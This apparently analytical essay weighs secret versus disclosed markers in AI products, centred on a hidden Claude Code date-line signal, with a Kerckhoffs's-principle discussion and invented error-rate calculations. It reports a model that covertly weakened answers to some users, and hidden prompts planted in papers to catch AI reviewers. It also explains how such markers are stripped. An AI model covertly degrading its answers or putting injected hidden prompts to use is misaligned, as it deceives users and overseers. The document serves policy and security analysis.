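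The organisers found 795 violations, about 1 per cent of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. Of them, 398 were the designated reviewers for papers submitted to the conference, and ICML rejected the 497 papers concerned, about 2 per cent of submissions. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had matched. The hidden text was publicly known for almost the entire review period, and the organisers acknowledge that it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the answer. It is not known how many reviewers broke the rule without being detected.

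NeurIPS 2026 bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots and hid instructions in the papers to catch those who do. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) gives two of the telltale phrases as "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used the same phrases for many papers, it lacked the protection of ICML's random draw. A person could also easily write "The claims of the paper" unprompted. The organisers would not discuss the prompts in detail because they thought doing so would make the prompts less effective, so outsiders cannot work out how often an honest reviewer would use the phrases by chance.

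The secrecy also put authors at risk of wrongful rejection. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, converted a NeurIPS paper to a Word document, saw the hidden text and initially rejected the paper because he thought the authors had planted it. His suspicion was reasonable, since FirstPrinciples describes authors who hid instructions in white or tiny text to influence AI reviewers, some of whom defended this as insurance against inattentive reviewers. Auer changed his mind after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it on Reddit. The organisers tell reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the paper, but this does not help when a reviewer rejects it without asking.

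Journalists have a similar problem with sources who send them AI-written answers. Waugh (2026) reports in *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* that Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts, some of whom appear not to exist. A journalist could put zero-width characters in a query and look for them in the reply, but this would mainly catch people who paste the question back, because a model writing a fresh answer would be unlikely to include the characters. Press Gazette's *How to spot AI written copy* describes services that check replies more directly, using AI-text detectors such as Pangram, though these also make mistakes.

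### The signals compared

| Signal | Purpose | What it can reveal | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date line in Claude Code | Catch resellers and distillation | The type of custom endpoint, and whether the computer is on mainland Chinese time | None until a user found it |
| Decoy tools in Claude Code | Spoil training data that rivals collect | Nothing about the user | Anthropic announced safeguards in general terms, and the leak exposed the decoys |
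| Check value in the attribution block | Detect programs posing as Claude Code | Whether the request came from the real program | In readable text under an unhelpful name; Anthropic later documented the block |
| Apostrophes at Genius | Show copying | That lyrics came from Genius | None at first; Genius later published the pattern as evidence |
| Separate canary string for each account | Trace a leaked system prompt | Which account's copy leaked | Up to the deployer |
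| BIG-bench canary string | Keep test questions out of training data | That a model trained on text containing the string | Full, including the string |
| Hidden instructions at ICML | Enforce a ban on AI-written reviews | That a reviewer probably used a model | Reviewers agreed to the ban, the hidden text was public for most of the review period, and the organisers later published the method |
| Hidden instructions at NeurIPS | Enforce a ban on uploading papers to chatbots | That a reviewer probably uploaded the paper | The ban is in the handbook; the organisers confirm that the prompts exist but withhold the details |

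## The case for keeping markers secret

Companies usually hide markers to catch people who are trying to avoid detection. The case for secrecy is that resellers and distillers disguise where their requests come from and would remove any signal they knew about. Anthropic has said little in defence of the Claude Code marker beyond calling it an anti-abuse experiment, so this section reconstructs the argument from its reports on distillation and from advice the US government gave AI companies in September 2026.

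### Distillation through false accounts

AI laboratories routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of doing so, and on 10 June it wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. In the letter, quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic called the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". The Alibaba figures below come from Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

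| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000, shared among DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | (as above) |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. The real traffic was probably less even, but the average suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to find the campaign just by looking for heavy users. In February, Anthropic described looking for patterns across accounts instead, such as variations of one prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

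The number of exchanges does not show how much a company gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the February total, but some of its prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such reasoning is valuable training data because it can teach a model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind them. But there is other evidence that such copying happens. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first observed in early July 2026, to extract the reasoning that its models produce before answering, which OpenAI withholds from users. Belanger, drawing on The Washington Post, reports that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences found substantial signs of distillation in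 most Chinese models. One of Alibaba's models sometimes identified itself as Claude. It could have learned to do this from Claude's answers posted online, so this does not prove that Alibaba used false accounts.

Anthropic says it is worried about safety, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. In October it cited Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, which it accused of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Anthropic also has a commercial motive, since distillation lets competitors catch up at a fraction of the cost. Both are reasons to stop distillation, but neither shows that the method for stopping it should be secret.

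### Unauthorised resale

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so people in China who want it often turn to resellers. The Washington Post found resellers charging $1 a month for access to free models and as little as $12 for subscriptions that can cost $100, according to Belanger. A reseller charging $12 would need nine customers to cover a $100 subscription, so these resellers must either share accounts among many people or get them for much less than the full price.

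Resale also helps distillers hide. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A single account in such a network might serve students and hobbyists as well as an AI laboratory. Knowing a request's route is therefore useful to a provider, because the text of any one request may look innocent.

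### The US advisory and the replies

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US government advisory published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from US models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, they sent requests through cloud companies, intermediaries that automatically obscure information about the user, and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

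All six companies have a matching keyword in Claude Code's list. Alibaba's is "dashscope", the name of its service for developers, and Z.AI has both "zhipu" and "bigmodel". This suggests that Anthropic chose the keywords to catch companies it already suspected. The overlap is weak independent confirmation, because the agencies may have relied on information from Anthropic. The list also includes companies the advisory does not accuse, such as Baichuan and 01.AI.

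The advisory describes the campaigns as likely known to the Chinese government, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction. At least one of the advisory's dates is also wrong, because it places DeepSeek's distillation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025.

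China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, which adds that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Alibaba had not commented on Anthropic's earlier accusation either, as of Belanger's article in July. The public therefore has only a general denial to weigh against the detailed allegations, though the companies' silence is not an admission.

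### From enforcement to secrecy

The argument for secrecy starts from a provider's right to decide who may use its service and on what terms. Distillation isn't in itself illegal, though Belanger reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have urged the US government to treat these campaigns as intellectual property theft. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, also describes Anthropic as calling for government help. For now, a provider depends largely on enforcing its own terms, which requires recognising who is breaking them.

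When a request comes through a reseller's relay, the provider sees the reseller's account and internet address but not the customer. A marker that Claude Code adds to the prompt on the customer's computer can carry information about that customer through the relay to the provider.

Anthropic found the campaigns it announced in February without the marker, which first appeared in a public version in April. It identified the companies behind them from internet addresses, data attached to requests and signs of shared infrastructure, and it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. A defender of the marker could reply that nobody knows how many campaigns these methods missed. The accused companies could also have changed how they operated once Anthropic described how it had caught them. MiniMax had already adapted quickly once, redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new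 Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

The next step in the argument is that a distiller who knows about a signal will remove it. This is very plausible for a marker in the prompt, since Thereallo notes that changing the hostname or the time zone is enough to defeat it. Other signals remain more useful after disclosure. A distiller who knows that a provider looks for heavy use must slow down or obtain more accounts, which takes time or money. Avoiding a known marker takes almost no effort, so markers depend on secrecy more than most detection methods do.

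The US agencies make a similar case for keeping a different measure secret. They recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, for example by giving less detailed reasoning. As SecureWorld explains, the advisory recommends against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew about the change could find a way around it. However, it recommends that companies tell safety researchers and outside evaluators. The agencies also warn that Chinese companies have systems that check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, which suggests that a secret measure may not stay secret for long.

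The Next Web objects that if the provider wrongly suspects a customer, that customer would receive worse answers and have no way to know. A marker is easier to defend on this point because by itself it only records a category. A wrongly marked customer may lose nothing unless the provider acts on the record.

If a signal is worthless once known, a provider that wants to use one must not announce it. This argument is stronger for keeping the encoding secret than for keeping the marker's existence secret. The US agencies told every distiller that providers might be altering answers when they published their advice, and they evidently expected the measure to remain useful. A distiller who knew only that Claude Code marks some requests would still have to find out how. But even a general notice would give distillers a reason to search the program, which is probably the best argument for keeping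 the marker's existence secret too.

### The comparison with fraud and spam

Companies that fight fraud and spam commonly keep their signals private for the same reason. If an e-mail service published the exact score at which it treats a message as spam, spammers would adjust their messages to score just below it. If a bank announced that it checked every transfer above $5,000, many fraudsters would soon keep their transfers just under that amount. Honest customers benefit from this secrecy because they bear some of the cost of fraud and have little need to know the rules.

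The comparison with fraud checks and spam filters supports keeping the detection rules secret better than it supports hiding the whole practice. People generally know that their bank looks for suspicious payments and that their e-mail service filters spam, even if they don't know how. Banks and e-mail services also work largely with payments and messages they have to process anyway, whereas Claude Code read settings on the user's computer and passed on a conclusion about them in a sentence that appeared to give only the date. A provider could answer that fraud checks also use information from customers' devices. That is a fair defense of collecting the information, but it does not explain why users should not know about it.

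### How little the marker revealed

Defenders can also argue that the marker was less intrusive than ordinary telemetry. Telemetry could have reported the gateway's full hostname and exact time zone, whereas the marker reported only broad categories. Its three bits could divide a million users into at most eight groups, averaging at least 125,000 users each. Anthropic would have needed 20 bits to give each of those users a separate label.

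The groups were probably far from equal, however, and a rare mark reveals more than a common one. If one user in 1,000 had a particular mark, it would narrow a million users down to 1,000. That is about 10 bits of information, even though the marker has only eight states. And if the account that sent the request had a single user, the marker's small size would have offered little protection, because Anthropic could have learned something about a known customer.

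A stronger defence is that the marker had limited reach. It did not affect anyone on the official endpoint, or people outside China whose gateway matched nothing on Anthropic's hidden lists. Anthropic could have marked every request sent through a custom endpoint, but it chose a narrower set. This spared many lawful users, although they had no way to know it.

### Anthropic's reply to Beijing

On 8 July, China's industry ministry warned of a "built-in monitoring mechanism" that could send sensitive information to a remote server without the user's consent. It advised developers to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. Chow reports that Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using the product.

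This is a reasonable answer to anyone in China who complains that Anthropic tried to detect and exclude them. A company that does not offer a service in a country needs some way to recognise requests from there, and people who get around the restriction can hardly expect the company to help them stay hidden. The restriction also makes the warning odd, because it advised people to upgrade a product that Anthropic did not offer them.

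The reply does not address consent, which was the ministry's main complaint. Someone who uses a program without permission has not thereby agreed to let it secretly report on them.

The argument that people in China were never authorised also leaves out lawful users elsewhere. The time zone check read the computer's clock setting, which does not always match its location. A programmer in Singapore might keep her laptop on Shanghai time to match a client's working day. If she also used her employer's gateway, her date line would have slashes. The hostname checks could affect people anywhere, such as the group in Berlin whose gateway had "deepseek" in its name. A European company might also have used one of the listed routing services without knowing that Anthropic had listed it. Not every such use outside China is lawful, since Anthropic also excludes Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries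 and forbids unauthorised resale. But the lack of authorisation in China is no reason to mark the prompts of customers who were following the rules, or to keep the marking secret from them.

### Which premises are open to test

Much of the argument rests on factual claims that evidence could confirm or refute, though some of that evidence is available only to Anthropic. The argument also rests on the legal and moral premises that the provider has a right to enforce its terms and that catching abusers justifies keeping lawful users uninformed. The second premise depends partly on how many lawful users the marker affected.

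| Premise | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers and resellers break providers' terms on a large scale | Factual | Account records, and independent tests of the copied models |
| Providers may enforce their terms | Legal and moral | Contracts, the law and views about fair dealing |
| Other methods miss abuse that a marker would catch | Factual | The number of abusive accounts that only the marker revealed |
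| Abusers remove a signal once they know of it | Factual | Whether marked requests fell sharply after 30 June 2026 |
| Abusers do not find an unannounced signal by themselves | Factual | Whether marked requests had already fallen before that date |
| Disclosing a marker's existence helps abusers nearly as much as disclosing its encoding | Factual | How quickly people find a marker when they know only that there is one |
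| The benefit justifies keeping lawful users uninformed | Moral, with a factual part | The number of lawful users marked, and what the provider did with the records |

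## The case for disclosure and the case for prohibition

Most critics of the Claude Code marker objected that Anthropic did not tell the people whose requests it marked. They did not dispute that Anthropic may look for resellers and distillers. On their view, a company may use a marker if users know about it. A stricter position would forbid companies to hide signals in a model's context even if they announce them. Thereallo made the best-known case for disclosure. The main premises for a ban come from *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company Antiy.

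### Thereallo's argument

Thereallo points out that Claude Code, a coding agent, can read programmers' files, run commands, install software and publish changes, and that it may accidentally repeat a password while summarising something. Programmers accept these risks because the tool saves them time. In return, Thereallo argues, the tool should be "boring", meaning that it does nothing that would surprise someone who had read its documentation.

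Thereallo objects to using a hidden marker. Nobody can watch everything a coding agent does, so users depend on its maker's description, and a small departure from that description gives them a reason to wonder about larger ones. Thereallo does not claim that the marker did any damage, calls it "not a malicious feature", and accepts that a known reseller's address is a useful clue.

Anthropic could also have made the same check openly, by putting the result in a documented telemetry field, publishing the policy and mentioning the change in the release notes. A hypothetical field named "endpoint_category" with the value "listed domain" would convey the same information as the curly apostrophe. Amplifying, a site that catalogued the source code leaked in March, found that Claude Code's request-logging code already recognised seven gateways, so adding another field would probably have taken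 little work.

The usual reply is that a dishonest relay would delete such a field. Thereallo answers that the hidden version is just as easy to defeat, because an abuser can change the hostname or time zone, modify the program, or run it inside another program that alters its output. The marker would then mostly catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". This argument is plausible for a determined distiller but less convincing for a careless reseller, who might delete a documented field but not think to check an apostrophe. Thereallo has no figures on whom the marker caught, and the article's claim that the marker "punishes" ordinary developers goes too far, since nobody has published a case of Anthropic acting against an account because of it.

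Thereallo's last point is that hiding the signal makes "every other privacy claim harder to believe". According to Antiy's summary, Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude Code's telemetry does not include code or file paths by default. The marker did not contradict this, because it contained neither and was not sent as telemetry. But a company that had turned telemetry off would hardly have expected Claude Code to send information about its network another way. One hidden marker doesn't prove any other statement false, but users can no longer assume that a statement about one channel covers the others, or that the release notes list every change that matters to them.

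### Other critics, and the flag nobody can contest

According to The Decoder, LegitMichel777, who found the marker first, called it "a fundamental violation of user trust". LegitMichel777 also warned that a program with this much access could be used for remote control or data theft. That is true of any coding agent, and the marker did neither. The security company Malwarebytes argued more modestly that people who install such a tool expect bugs and perhaps some telemetry, but not a hidden channel that encodes where their traffic goes. According to Agentpedia, the complaint in Claude Code's issue tracker was about the lack of disclosure and consent, and the researcher Adnane Khan described the marker as "a covert information channel embedded in system prompts".

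Belanger reports that privacy advocates, whom she does not name, took the code as evidence that Anthropic would go too far in monitoring its users. She also attributes the phrase "serious breach of user trust" to Thereallo, whose article does not contain it and is milder in tone.

Secrecy also makes it harder for users marked by mistake to correct the error. Suppose Anthropic had suspended the Berlin university group's account partly because of the "deepseek" in its gateway's name. The group could have appealed and described its research, but it would not have known to explain that the name was misleading, because it had no idea anyone was looking at it. One of Antiy's conditions for an acceptable system is that users can appeal. If a mark leads to a block, a limit or different treatment by the model, Antiy says, the user should be able to see the reason and correct the error.

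A company could meet part of this demand without announcing a marker in advance, by giving its reason only when it acts against an account. This would avoid warning everyone else. However, abusers would receive the same explanations, and a reseller with thousands of accounts could sacrifice a few to learn how they were detected. Users whom the company quietly recorded but never acted against would still get no explanation.

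### Three forms of disclosure

A company can tell the public that a marker exists, publish its details, or explain it in confidence to an outside auditor. Each form of disclosure gives users something different.

| Form | What users gain | What abusers learn | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | They know that the company uses a marker, why, and on what data, and can decide whether to accept it | That there is something to look for, and which data to disguise | Antiy, as a minimum; Anthropic, for its output watermark |
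| Detail | They can check their own requests and correct a misleading setting | How to remove or imitate the signal | Thereallo, who wants a documented field and a visible policy |
| Confidential audit | Someone independent can examine what the company does with the records | Nothing, unless the auditor leaks it | The US agencies, for altered answers to suspected distillers |

Thereallo's article in effect supplied disclosure of detail, which appears to be the most complete kind, but what Anthropic's servers did with marked requests is still unknown. An auditor with access to the servers could find out how many requests carried a mark, how many of those came from lawful customers, and whether Anthropic kept the results.

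If a company allows an audit but keeps the marker's existence secret from users, they don't know there is anything to examine and still can't contest a mark. They also have to trust the auditor, whom the company may have chosen and may be paying. Neither Thereallo nor Antiy proposes a confidential audit. The closest precedent is the US agencies' advice to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, but it concerns altered answers, not markers. An audit would work best if the company also disclosed that the marker exists, because users would know about the practice and someone else could check the parts they can't see.

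How a company discloses something also matters, as Anthropic had found three weeks before the marker came to light. On 9 June it released the model Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of the card that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some users' requests about advanced AI development without notifying them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. By contrast, Anthropic notified users when it switched them to a less powerful model for requests about cybersecurity and biology.

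Anthropic had thus disclosed the practice, including an estimate of its reach. The announcement still caused an outcry, including among AI safety experts who usually side with the company. By the next day Anthropic had promised to make the limits visible, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the "invisible aspect". Weakening an answer does more direct harm than marking a request, so part of the anger would not apply to the marker. But the episode shows that a sentence deep in a long document is a poor way to notify the people affected. It also shows that Anthropic thought it could make a safeguard against misuse visible and still keep using it. The marker was still in Claude Code when Anthropic apologised.

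### Kerckhoffs's principle

Supporters of disclosure can also draw on a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Because many people have to use the method, it will leak sooner or later and is hard to replace, while a key is short and its owner can change it quickly.

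By this standard, the Claude Code marker was badly designed. It had no secret key, since every copy of the program used the same rules and contained the number that unscrambled the lists. Once one person had reverse-engineered the program, the marker was no longer secret in any copy, and Anthropic could have restored secrecy only by designing a new marker. A supporter of disclosure can conclude that a company should rely only on signals that still work after publication, because publishing them would do little harm.

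The analogy fails because a cipher only has to keep a message unreadable, and the contents stay secret even if the enemy intercepts the message and destroys it. A marker has to arrive, so an opponent can defeat it by destroying it, even without understanding it.

Suppose Anthropic had used a secret key to decide which apostrophes in a long system prompt carried the signal. The key would hide the marker's meaning, but a relay operator who knew the general method could still erase the marker with a short script that changed every apostrophe to U+0027 and wrote every date with hyphens. The key also would not help the program recognise a reseller who had moved to a new address with an innocent name, because the reseller chooses the information that the marker encodes.

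Cryptography can help if the signal is compulsory. The attribution block in Claude Code contained a check value that Anthropic's server could verify. If the server refused every request without a valid value, a relay could not get around the check just by deleting the value, even if Anthropic had documented how it worked. Including the endpoint category in the calculation would also make that category harder for a relay to alter. This weakens the objection that relays would strip out any disclosed field. However, the program runs on the user's computer, so a skilled opponent could still extract any secret used to calculate the value, or give the program a false hostname.

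Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good reason not to rely on a marker staying secret, but a company may still lose something by disclosing it on the first day.

### A watermark that Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced its output watermark in a notice published to meet a European rule. It tells users that the watermark is invisible, does not change the meaning or quality of an answer, and stays with the text when someone copies it. The notice lists the models that support the watermark and the products it covers, including Claude Code.

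Anthropic has told the public that the watermark exists, what it is for and where it fails. Only eligible organisations can ask to use the detector, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and businesses that must check their own output. Anthropic has not published the method. United Nations University infers from published research that a secret key probably steers the model's choice among words that are about equally likely.

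The notice discloses weaknesses that an evader could use. It says that heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can remove the watermark, and that very short passages may not carry a reliable one. It also lists three settings that can make the watermark unreliable for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It adds that a detected watermark doesn't prove Claude wrote the text, since people use Claude to proofread and translate their own work.

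This example shows that a signal can be imperceptible without being secret. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic could have announced the Claude Code marker and kept it useful. The watermark is meant to tell people where a text came from, so announcing it serves its purpose, and it can do some good even if determined people remove it. The marker was meant to catch those determined people, so secrecy was more useful to the company. It also described the user's computer and network rather than the model's answer, which makes disclosure more important to the user.

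Even a good notice may not reach the people who need it. United Nations University points out that a professor or hiring manager may act on a detected watermark without having read Anthropic's explanation of its limits. Similarly, an employee whose company set up the gateway may not have read a notice about a marker in the context.

### Antiy's case for prohibition

Antiy dated its report 8 July 2026, the day China's industry ministry issued its warning. The company writes openly from the viewpoint of China's national security interests, says its assessment agrees with the authorities', and urges China to build its own AI systems. It therefore has reasons to present an American product as dangerous. Even so, it finds insufficient evidence that the marker was spyware or stole code, and it treats the servers' use of the marker as an inference. It wrongly dates the Reddit post to March, when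 the experiment began, instead of the end of June.

Antiy prefers the term "backdoor risk". Users assume that the context contains their task and the material needed for it. Antiy argues that if a program also puts a hidden signal about the user's environment there, the prompt becomes a "control surface for model behavior", because the model might respond differently when the signal is present. In a program that can run commands, a different response could do damage. Users would have trouble finding the cause, since many logging systems convert unusual characters to ordinary ones, losing the evidence. Antiy has no proof that Claude's behaviour changed.

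Adding "risk" partly answers Penligent's objection to the word "backdoor", but it also makes the term very broad. Anthropic could change Claude Code's behaviour far more through an ordinary software update than through an apostrophe, so anyone who distrusts the company that much has a reason to avoid the program altogether. Antiy has a stronger complaint, which is that users could not audit the signal. A notice alone would not fix this, because users would know the signal existed but still could not see what it conveyed about them.

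Antiy's other main argument is that sorting users by country is wrong in itself. It reasons that companies train their models on knowledge from the whole world and so owe the whole world access to them. It cites UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which call for fairness and non-discrimination. In Antiy's view, companies should restrict dangerous conduct rather than restrict people because of their origins. They should make low-risk abilities as widely available as possible and control high-risk ones through identity checks, audits and limits on particular uses.

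If this is right, disclosing the marker would not have made it acceptable. But the argument is mainly against Anthropic's openly announced decision not to serve China, and it would apply equally to a visible question about nationality on a sign-up page. Antiy also concedes that checks based on time zones are "within reasonable expectations" for a company that must follow legal restrictions, which is in tension with its broader claim.

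A narrower version of the argument does not depend on whether Anthropic should serve China. A .cn address shows where an organisation registered a domain name, and a computer's time zone setting shows which time its user keeps, but neither is evidence of distillation. A programmer in Singapore who works on Shanghai time has done nothing that Anthropic forbids, and a check for suspicious conduct would not have flagged her.

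Antiy asks that a company tell users which signals the program adds, collect no more than it needs, keep the method in proportion to the aim, allow appeals, and make the signals auditable. It does not call for a ban on markers, but its demands would in practice prohibit covert ones, because a signal that users can audit is no longer hidden from them. A company that met the demands could still check for resellers.

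A general ban on hidden signals would prohibit more than the Claude Code case requires. It would also stop a deployer from putting a unique canary string in each account's system prompt to trace leaks, even though such a string need not contain anything about the user's computer. Legislators or companies could instead forbid only hidden signals derived from a user's device, network or location.

### A notice for the Claude Code marker

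The following notice, of exactly 100 words, would have disclosed the marker's existence without its encoding:

> When you set Claude Code to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's, it checks that address and your computer's time zone. It may add a signal about the result to the text sent to the model, in a form you are unlikely to notice. We use this signal to detect unauthorised resale and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The signal does not contain the address or your files. We do not publish how it works, because abusers could remove it. If we restrict your account, you can ask for a review.

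Anthropic could have displayed the notice the first time the program started with a custom endpoint, and also included it in the documentation. This would have shown it to the people it concerned, and users with the normal endpoint would not have needed to read it. The draft notice does not call the signal anonymous, because Anthropic might have been able to connect it to a person.

A defender of secrecy would object that the first sentence gives away too much. A distiller who read it could rename the gateway and change the computer's time zone without learning about apostrophes. Resellers would have a little more trouble, because they choose their own hostnames but do not control their customers' time zone settings. To hide the time zone, they would have to tell every customer to change it, or find the signal and erase it themselves. So keeping the encoding secret would protect the time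 zone check better than the hostname checks. Anthropic could have written "some connection settings" instead, but then the Berlin group would not have known that its gateway's name could matter.

The notice would largely resolve Thereallo's complaint that Anthropic did not "say so plainly." Users would know that the program made the check and why, and a company that objected could stop using the program or ask Anthropic about its gateway. Users would still have to take Anthropic's word that the signal contained no more than the notice described. Thereallo would probably still ask why the signal was not in a named field, and the only reason given in the notice is that abusers would remove it.

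Chow reports that the Chinese ministry's main complaint in its warning was the lack of consent. The notice would not amount to consent, because users still could not refuse the signal and keep the gateway. Anthropic could hardly have let users turn the signal off, since distillers would have done so. It could have made accepting the signal a condition of using a custom endpoint, but an employee whose company requires the gateway would have little choice.

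The notice would partly meet Antiy's demands for transparency and appeals. Under the notice, Anthropic promises a review after a restriction but not an explanation, and a user whom Anthropic recorded but did not restrict would have nothing to appeal. The notice also omits the fact most likely to offend, that the program tested for the time zones of one country. Anthropic could have added "including whether it is set to mainland Chinese time" after the mention of the time zone. The programmer in Singapore would then have known why her clock mattered, and a distiller would have learned little more, because Anthropic's refusal to serve China was already public. Antiy would still object to sorting people by country, however the notice was worded.

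## Does secrecy make a marker work?

The case for secrecy depends on a hidden marker catching abusers whom a known one would miss. How much secrecy helps also depends on the share of abusers the marker catches, the share of lawful users it flags by mistake, how common abuse is among the people it checks, and how long the secret lasts. For the Claude Code marker, outsiders know roughly how long the secret lasted but not the other three figures.

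### An invented example

Suppose people run 1,000,000 Claude Code sessions a month through custom endpoints, and 1 per cent of these, or 10,000, involve resale or distillation. Suppose also that a secret marker flags 60 per cent of the abusive sessions and 2 per cent of the rest. That gives 6,000 correct flags (10,000 × 0.60) and 19,800 false ones (990,000 × 0.02), so 23 per cent of the flags are correct (6,000 / 25,800). Most flags are false because lawful sessions outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, even though the marker is 30 times as likely to flag an abusive session as a lawful one.

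Now suppose the provider discloses the marker, and so many abusers avoid it that it flags only 10 per cent of their sessions. It then produces 1,000 correct flags and the same 19,800 false ones, so about 5 per cent of the flags are right. That figure may be slightly too low, because lawful users could react too. The Berlin group, for instance, could rename its gateway. If such changes halved the false flags to 9,900, about 9 per cent of the flags would be right.

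The result depends heavily on how common abuse is. If 10 per cent of the sessions were abusive, 77 per cent of the secret marker's flags would be right. The true share of abusive sessions could be well above 1 per cent, since Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns it announced in February, but nobody outside the company knows how many lawful gateways there are for comparison.

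A single error rate also hides differences in how strong the marks are as evidence. A gateway at claude-opus.top is much stronger evidence of resale than a computer set to Shanghai time. Anthropic's server could have acted on some of the eight versions of the date line and ignored others.

### Combining the marker with other signals

A provider can also wait for a second signal before it acts. Suppose it checks each account's pattern of use, and this check flags 50 per cent of abusive sessions and 1 per cent of lawful ones, whether or not abusers know about it. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the results are:

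| Rule for flagging a session | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret marker alone | 6,000 | 19,800 | 23% |
| Disclosed marker alone | 1,000 | 19,800 | 5% |
| Usage check alone | 5,000 | 9,900 | 34% |
| Usage check and secret marker agree | 3,000 | 198 | 94% |
| Usage check and disclosed marker agree | 500 | 198 | 72% |

Even when the marker is secret, requiring both signals misses 70 per cent of the abuse, but the flags that remain are reliable enough to act on. Secrecy raises the number of these flags from 500 to 3,000. On these figures, a secret marker is useful when combined with other signals but performs poorly alone.

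In practice the mistakes are probably related. A company that sends many programmers' requests through one gateway might match the hostname list and also use its accounts in a way that resembles resale. If 20 per cent of the lawful sessions with a mark, rather than 1 per cent, also failed the usage check, the false flags in the fourth row would rise from 198 to 3,960, and the share of flags that are correct would fall from 94 to 43 per cent.

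The harm from a false flag depends on what the provider does next. Anthropic's classifiers for stopping harmful answers have a first stage that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. More false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it does not refuse anything by itself. If a provider used a marker this way, a wrongly flagged customer's account would get a closer look. This is a smaller harm than suspension, though the customer still would not know about it.

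### How long the secret lasted

The secret lasted at most 89 days, from 2 April 2026, when the first public version with the marker came out, to 30 June, when Thereallo published the code. Some abusers may have known for weeks by then, since a reseller who found the marker had reason to keep quiet. The public discovery was partly luck, because the Reddit user who made it was investigating a different feature. But Anthropic had put the rules on every user's computer, where people could find them, whereas Genius could keep the rule for its apostrophes on its own machines.

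In the invented example, a secret marker produces 6,000 correct flags a month and a disclosed one produces 1,000. If the secret marker is withdrawn after three months, as Anthropic's was, it produces 18,000 in total. The disclosed marker takes 18 months to reach that total, but no scandal over secrecy would force the provider to withdraw it. A provider that needs results quickly would still prefer the secret marker, because catching accounts earlier prevents more damage.

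The marker did not prevent the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign of April to June, although it was in use and unknown to the public throughout, and its lists covered Alibaba. It may have helped Anthropic trace the exchanges, since the company wrote to the senators only five days after the campaign ended, but Anthropic has not said that it did.

The marker's reach was likely limited because only Claude Code wrote the date line. A distiller who sent Claude questions through a different program would have produced no marked line, however well Anthropic kept the secret. The marker was better suited to detecting resellers, whose customers wanted to use Claude Code.

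Thereallo objects that any serious adversary could defeat the signal. This is probably true of an adversary who knows about the signal, but it counts against secrecy only if serious adversaries were already inspecting the program. Some probably were, given the money and effort these campaigns involve, though there is no evidence either way.

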